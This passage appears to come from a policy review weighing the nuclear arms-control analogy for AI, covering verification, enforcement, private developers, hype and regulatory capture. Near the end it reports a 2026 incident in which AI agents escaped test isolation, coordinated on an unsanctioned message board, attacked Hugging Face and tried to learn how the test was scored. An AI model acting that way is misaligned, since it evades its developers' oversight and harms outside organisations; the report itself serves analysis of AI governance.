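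One objection to a verified limit on AI is that no government would agree to it. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes, and that the United States currently prefers to shield its industry from any regulation. Choussat and Khoja reply that these secrets are leaking anyway, through employees who change jobs, published research, spying and hacking.

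This reply isn't very convincing, because a government that loses secrets to spies can still try to stop the losses, and would find it much harder to defend handing secrets over by treaty. Their nuclear precedent has a similar weakness. Choussat and Khoja recall that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases. *If you can't trust then verify* cites the American inspectors who spent two decades outside a Russian missile factory, X-raying every container big enough to hold a banned missile. But those X-rays revealed very little about how to build a better missile, while an AI company's code and work logs are largely about how to build a better model. The proposal makes more sense as something to have ready for a crisis, when governments might accept terms they would now refuse and couldn't wait years for new chips.

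Daley doubts that better technology will solve the problem of verification, because the access that reassures one side also exposes the other. A missile silo is conspicuous and has one purpose, whereas a fermenter might be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and inspecting it may reveal commercial secrets. A large training cluster is conspicuous like a silo but has many uses like a fermenter, since the same machines may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

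Better AI analysis makes compliance data more revealing. A rival might use a series of harmless-looking reports to work out the pace of a company's experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its chips. The inspected state therefore provides less data, the other side becomes less sure and asks for more, and the inspected state grows warier still. Daley wants monitoring systems that let the inspected party verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but expects this only to slow the cycle, not end it.

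### Finding what nobody declared

A state can declare its sites honestly and build another one in secret. The IAEA's early checks concentrated on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections, governments greatly strengthened the system. Inspectors now use tips from national intelligence agencies, and in states that have accepted an Additional Protocol they can investigate suspicious sites much more easily. Baker found no known major failure in this stronger system, or in the strongest systems for verifying missile treaties and test bans. That record is encouraging, but it includes at most a few known attempts to break the rules, and it would omit any violation that nobody caught.

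The IAEA also keeps a database of public information, which automatically collects news reports, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts twice a day and tags them by country and facility. Of the three tools that Krawec discusses in detail, this is the most feasible to copy for AI, because independent researchers could build one without permission. They could easily use it to find the largest projects. Brundage thinks monitors could keep track of the ten biggest data centres, which cost billions of dollars each, but would find the top 100 much harder and the top 1,000 harder still. Monitors might also struggle to learn whether a company had switched off a safety feature that was slowing its automated research.

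Daley expects opponents of an AI treaty to treat every imaginable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it, and concludes that "we will not prove the negative". Nuclear negotiators couldn't prove it either. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each number was a political judgement, rather than a technical one, about how much doubt a government could accept. The talks failed, and the treaty the two sides signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

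Panda and McKeon agree that politics has been the main obstacle to nuclear verification, and they urge governments not to plan around the worst case. That advice is hard to follow with superintelligence, because a government may believe that a single undetected project would decide everything. Daley concedes that a country expecting a lasting and decisive lead would have no incentive to accept monitoring.

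Panda and McKeon also call definitions and mechanics "really annoying (and critical)", and want the technical work to begin even while an agreement looks unlikely. There is a good nuclear precedent for this. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing methods that later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The treaty's network of about 300 sensor stations monitors for explosions and samples the air. The network works, but the treaty has never entered into force because several countries that must ratify it have not. Daley points out that AI specialists probably don't have two decades.

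### Catching a cheat and stopping one

Monitors have to catch a violation while there is still time to respond. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year away from a bomb. Brundage thinks some important changes in AI could take hours, minutes or even seconds, though the most dangerous ones may take months. Daley says monitors have given no warning if they discover a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model.

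Even early detection doesn't stop a violator by itself. The IAEA can inspect and report, but it can't punish. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) shows this with the case of Iran. Whistleblowers exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme, inspectors confirmed the violation, and sanctions led to a nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The United States withdrew two years later. Brundage, writing during the bombing of Iran, observes that hardly anyone disputed the agency's main findings. But the United States and Israel apparently disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspectors can't measure.

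Wasil's other cases come from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which does for chemical weapons much of what the IAEA does for nuclear ones. It found Syria in violation in 2021 and suspended its privileges, but Russia's support for Syria blocked stronger action in the UN Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia faced American sanctions and lost its seat on the organisation's governing council, but there was no official investigation.

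The most likely violators of an AI treaty are the United States and China, or companies based there, and both countries have a veto in the Security Council. Neither is well prepared to enforce a treaty at home. According to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, neither government has an institution that combines the ability to test models with national-security authority and access to top leaders. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, consider governing AI at home both harder and more urgent than building international frameworks.

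Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, rivals would enforce the limit by threatening to sabotage any dash for superintelligence, for example with cyberattacks. Critics object that rivals can't tell when the threshold is near. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, report David Abecassis's argument that once AI systems were designing their own successors, superintelligence might follow within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. They answer that most projections put it at months or years, and that poor visibility would make any race for superintelligence dangerous, even without deterrence. They would draw the line at fully autonomous AI research, and they argue that even a vague line can deter. American generals have never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. But fully autonomous research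 would be harder to detect than a power grid failure, because it would start inside a company and a rival would need spies or inspectors there to know about it. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to add transparency and verification to make deterrence more stable, but this would require much of the access that governments are now unwilling to give.

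## Private companies, hype and who gains from the comparison

Critics count private ownership of AI among the main weaknesses of the nuclear analogy. The nuclear powers could make promises about their arsenals because they owned them, but a government that signs a limit on AI is promising that its companies will keep to it. The American government, for example, owns none of the leading AI models. Other critics object that the comparison exaggerates the danger, or that it benefits the companies and countries already ahead.

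### Governments built the bomb, companies build AI

In 2023, companies worldwide built 51 notable machine-learning models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent about $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year. The private total is about 33 times the federal one, though including military research would narrow the gap.

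Bremmer and Suleyman argue that nuclear arms control is the wrong model for AI because, outside China, a handful of companies decide what AI models can do and who may use them. They say only those companies understand most of what they are building, so governments can't write workable rules alone. They want AI companies to attend the summits and sign the agreements. Suleyman, who ran the AI company Inflection at the time, had an obvious interest in that conclusion. Klyman and Piliero add that companies have strong commercial reasons to look for loopholes, and say that Nvidia, for example, repeatedly got around American export controls.

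But private ownership never put nuclear technology beyond a government's reach. The chemical company DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's plutonium plant at Hanford. In 1946 Congress gave the government ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it, and in 1954 it let private companies build reactors under licence. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies running the reactors set up a body to inspect one another's plants, in addition to the government regulator. A government could in principle license AI companies, put inspectors in them or take them over. Klyman and Piliero themselves point to the Outer Space Treaty, which holds each state responsible for what its companies do in space and so gives it a reason to control them.

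A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 gave some idea of how far the American government would go to pressure an AI company. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on "any lawful use". The Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to force Anthropic to remove the restrictions. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign adversaries.

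Some commentators argued about this in nuclear terms. In January Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that selling advanced Nvidia chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson took the comparison literally. He observed that nuclear weapons limit what other countries dare to do, which is why the United States could bomb Iran but not North Korea. He argued that if AI will be that powerful, a company that controls it and sets terms for the military is building a rival to the state. Thompson concluded that Anthropic had to either accept a subordinate position or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

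The podcast host Wiblin (2026) answered that Thompson might be right about how governments behave, but that being predictable doesn't make their behaviour acceptable. He also doubted that this reasoning explained what the Pentagon did, because a government that believed companies were building private nuclear weapons would regulate all of them, guard against leaks to China and ask Congress for new powers. Instead, the government punished a single company over a contract and signed a deal with OpenAI, which could build the same thing. Segal adds that the military was using Anthropic's model in operations against Iran even as the Pentagon designated the company a risk. So the nuclear argument seems to have come from commentators rather than from the Pentagon.

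The dispute partly supports the reply that states can control companies. The government could threaten a leading developer's business almost overnight. But it used procurement powers to do so, and Thompson himself thought Hegseth's order went beyond the law. The government had no settled rules about what an AI company may build. Bremmer no longer treats companies and governments as simple rivals. In GZERO Media's *why governments vs big tech is the wrong question*, he describes a follow-up essay about the "frightening fusion" of their power.

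Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, criticises much of the nuclear analogy but finds one use for it. An American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. The head of an AI company can similarly release a model that may harm millions of people, although the harm comes later and through whoever misuses it. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, and some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to decide. The parallel suggests that somebody besides a chief executive should have to approve the release of a dangerous model. If anything, the case is stronger for AI, because voters at least choose the president. A company's board may not be enough of a check, since OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and he was back within a week.

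LaRoche and Panda think governments should do this work at home before they aim for international frameworks. Nuclear history gives that order some support, since Congress put American atomic energy under a civilian commission in 1946, eleven years before the IAEA was founded. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are training can't make reliable declarations to foreign inspectors or credibly promise a rival that those companies will stop.

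The nuclear practices that look easiest to copy are also domestic. Hatz describes the research on domestic safety regulation as "quite optimistic". Its recommendations are a single outside regulator, compulsory reporting of accidents and near misses, and liability rules like those for nuclear plants, which make the operator responsible and require insurance. None of these measures requires China's consent or an AI equivalent of plutonium. Segal warns that overstepping could slow American innovation, which is a serious objection to a long halt but a much weaker one to accident reporting.

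### Whether the comparison exaggerates the danger

People understand how a nuclear war could kill millions. In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, Stewart (2023) objected that nobody had established a comparably credible way for AI to destroy the world. He thought researchers should keep looking for one, but he took from nuclear history the lesson that states act together only after they agree that a danger is real and roughly what it consists of.

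Stories that turn out to be false make such agreement harder. *Panic about overhyped AI risk could lead to the wrong kind of regulation*, by Kaushik and Korda, begins with one that went viral in 2023. In a supposed US Air Force simulation, a drone tried to kill its human operator because the operator stood in the way of its mission. The simulation never took place, and the official who had told the story later called it a thought experiment. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that nuclear comparisons inflate expectations of AI and distract from practical rules for particular sectors.

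Several writers on AI ethics also worry about distraction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* warns that a focus on rogue superintelligence could distract regulators and researchers from mass surveillance, disinformation and military misuse. Lazar, Narayanan and Howard (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, responded to the May 2023 statement on AI extinction risk by asking whether that risk was among humanity's most important and urgent problems. The safety engineer Khlaaf (2023), in *How AI Can Be Regulated Like Nuclear Energy*, objected that the comparisons rested on the unproven prospect that artificial general intelligence would soon emerge from language models. Her title indicates that she still saw a use for nuclear precedents, but from nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons.

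The distraction argument holds only if concern about extinction uses up attention that would otherwise go to present harms. That may happen in a legislature with time for one AI bill. The measures themselves compete less, because outside testing and accident reports would help with both present harms and extinction risk. Noema similarly argues that work on present problems would also reduce the longer-term risks.

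In *Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Stanford researchers argue that AI resembles nuclear winter more than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. They expect AI to cause harm in a similarly indirect way, as disinformation, polarisation and fake media disrupt one system after another. They also fear that comparing AI with a sudden nuclear attack will revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race dangerous. Their comparison better describes how the harm would happen, but it hardly makes the danger small, since a nuclear winter would kill more people than the explosions, according to some studies.

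The worry about all-or-nothing thinking seems to me the most serious part of the hype argument, because people who hear that AI is like the bomb may decide their country must get it first.

Gibbons recounts that in 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race for advanced AI. The following February, the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Bremmer and Suleyman observe that Washington and Beijing each fear the other gaining a lead more than they fear what the technology itself might do. According to Hatz, scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race, because the technology has so many civilian uses.

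In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues for taking the danger seriously before anyone has proved it, because the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. If there were a one-in-1,000 chance that AI would kill all eight billion people alive, the expected number of deaths would be eight million, which is too many to ignore. Stewart's missing path is therefore no reason to stop looking. But somebody still has to estimate the probability, and Price's rule can't show that the right response is an inspectorate, a treaty or anything else taken from nuclear control.

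Events in 2026 have given both sides better evidence than the drone story. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An August investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Though far from a path to extinction, the incident shows that AI agents can escape their developer's controls and attack an outside organisation together, which was only a thought experiment in 2023.

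In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Critics of the nuclear comparison can fairly cite that judgement, since nobody would call the risk from a nuclear arsenal low because the bombs were not yet powerful enough. But if the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, the reassurance will weaken as they improve.

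LaRoche and Panda's criticism applies even if the danger isn't exaggerated. In a passage from their essay *The Trouble With the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, reproduced in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News September 22, 2026* (2026), they write that the people who built the nuclear order had little precedent and started from the bomb as it was, whereas AI's leaders start from the resulting institutions and try to make AI fit them. LaRoche and Panda think this hides how fragile those institutions are and the dangers particular to AI. For example, releasing a powerful model to the public has no nuclear counterpart, so a government that looks only for counterparts could miss it.

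### Who would gain from nuclear-style controls

The venture capital firm a16z describes campaigners for AI rules as "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after two groups from the American prohibition of alcohol. The Baptists sincerely thought that alcohol was harmful, while the bootleggers profited because the law had shut down their legal competitors. On this account, AI companies that warn of catastrophe are hoping for rules that keep competitors out, though a16z has its own interest in making this argument because it invests in start-ups.

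Experts can gain from warnings too. In *Strange Stability* (2026), the Harvard historian Benjamin Wilson describes how Cold War scientists at universities and think tanks gained money and influence by advising the government on arms control. Much of the money paid for weapons research under what he calls a doctrine of "development without deployment".

Licensing could favour large AI companies because many of its costs are fixed. Suppose the tests, security and staff needed for a licence cost $20 million a year. A company that spends $10 billion a year on its models would pay an extra 0.2%, while a start-up that spends $40 million would pay an extra 50%. OpenAI's 2023 proposal avoided this by exempting weaker models, but an exemption based on compute would shrink as methods improved. At Ho's rate of tenfold a year, a 30,000-chip threshold would have to fall to 300 chips within two years,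 and a well-funded start-up can afford that many.

Rules on secrecy would hit open developers harder still. A company that sells access to a model can keep its weights secret and stay in business, but a developer of open-weight models can't, because it publishes its weights. Airbnb and DoorDash, which now use free Chinese models, might have to pay one of the companies that had asked for the rules. Thompson objects that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power.

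In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject non-proliferation as a general approach to AI because they think restricting powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce, concentrate power and create single points of failure. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand misuse, whoever has the technology. This is a good answer to dangers that defenders can keep up with, such as many software flaws, but a less convincing one to a pathogen that spreads faster than anyone can make a vaccine.

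The charge of self-interest came up again in November 2026, when Amodei proposed legislation for the leading AI developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve themselves.

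Some parts of the plan fit that description better than others. Assessments and resident evaluators would add fixed costs for any newcomer trying to reach the frontier. But the waiting period would delay the leading company first and give its competitors time to catch up, so a leader that only wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to want it.

A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. Some people who want controls also don't side with the companies. The Center for AI Safety, whose researchers proposed putting American and Chinese inspectors inside the leading developers, organised a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Wiblin has spent years calling for more government oversight of AI. The nuclear comparison also seems to be an unreliable way to protect a company. In the Pentagon dispute, Thompson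 used Amodei's own version of it to argue that the state could not leave Anthropic independent.

Among states, self-interest creates a bigger practical problem. A government can impose a licence on a small developer that resents it, but no one can impose a treaty on China or the United States. The Baruch Plan failed partly for this reason. It would have let the United States keep its bombs until international control was working, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to inspection and gave up its chance of building a bomb of its own. It would also have removed the veto over punishments. Moscow wanted existing bombs destroyed first. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. She also cites historical work attributing the failure to growing Cold War tension, concerns about sovereignty, excessive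 secrecy and domestic politics, so a fairer plan might have failed too.

A freeze on AI today would raise the same suspicion. In May 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's AI computing-cluster performance and China had 15%, according to Segal. If both stopped adding chips, the American advantage would stay at five to one. Altman's proposal for an American-led forum that grants access to frontier models would give China even more reason for suspicion, because the United States would help decide who got access.

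Unequal agreements can still succeed. Most countries joined the NPT even though it recognises only five nuclear-weapon states, and a country that cannot expect to build a frontier model might reasonably accept limits in return for access to one. China is in a different position because it is already building frontier models. Boudreaux and colleagues think an NPT-like agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and see some benefit in restraint.
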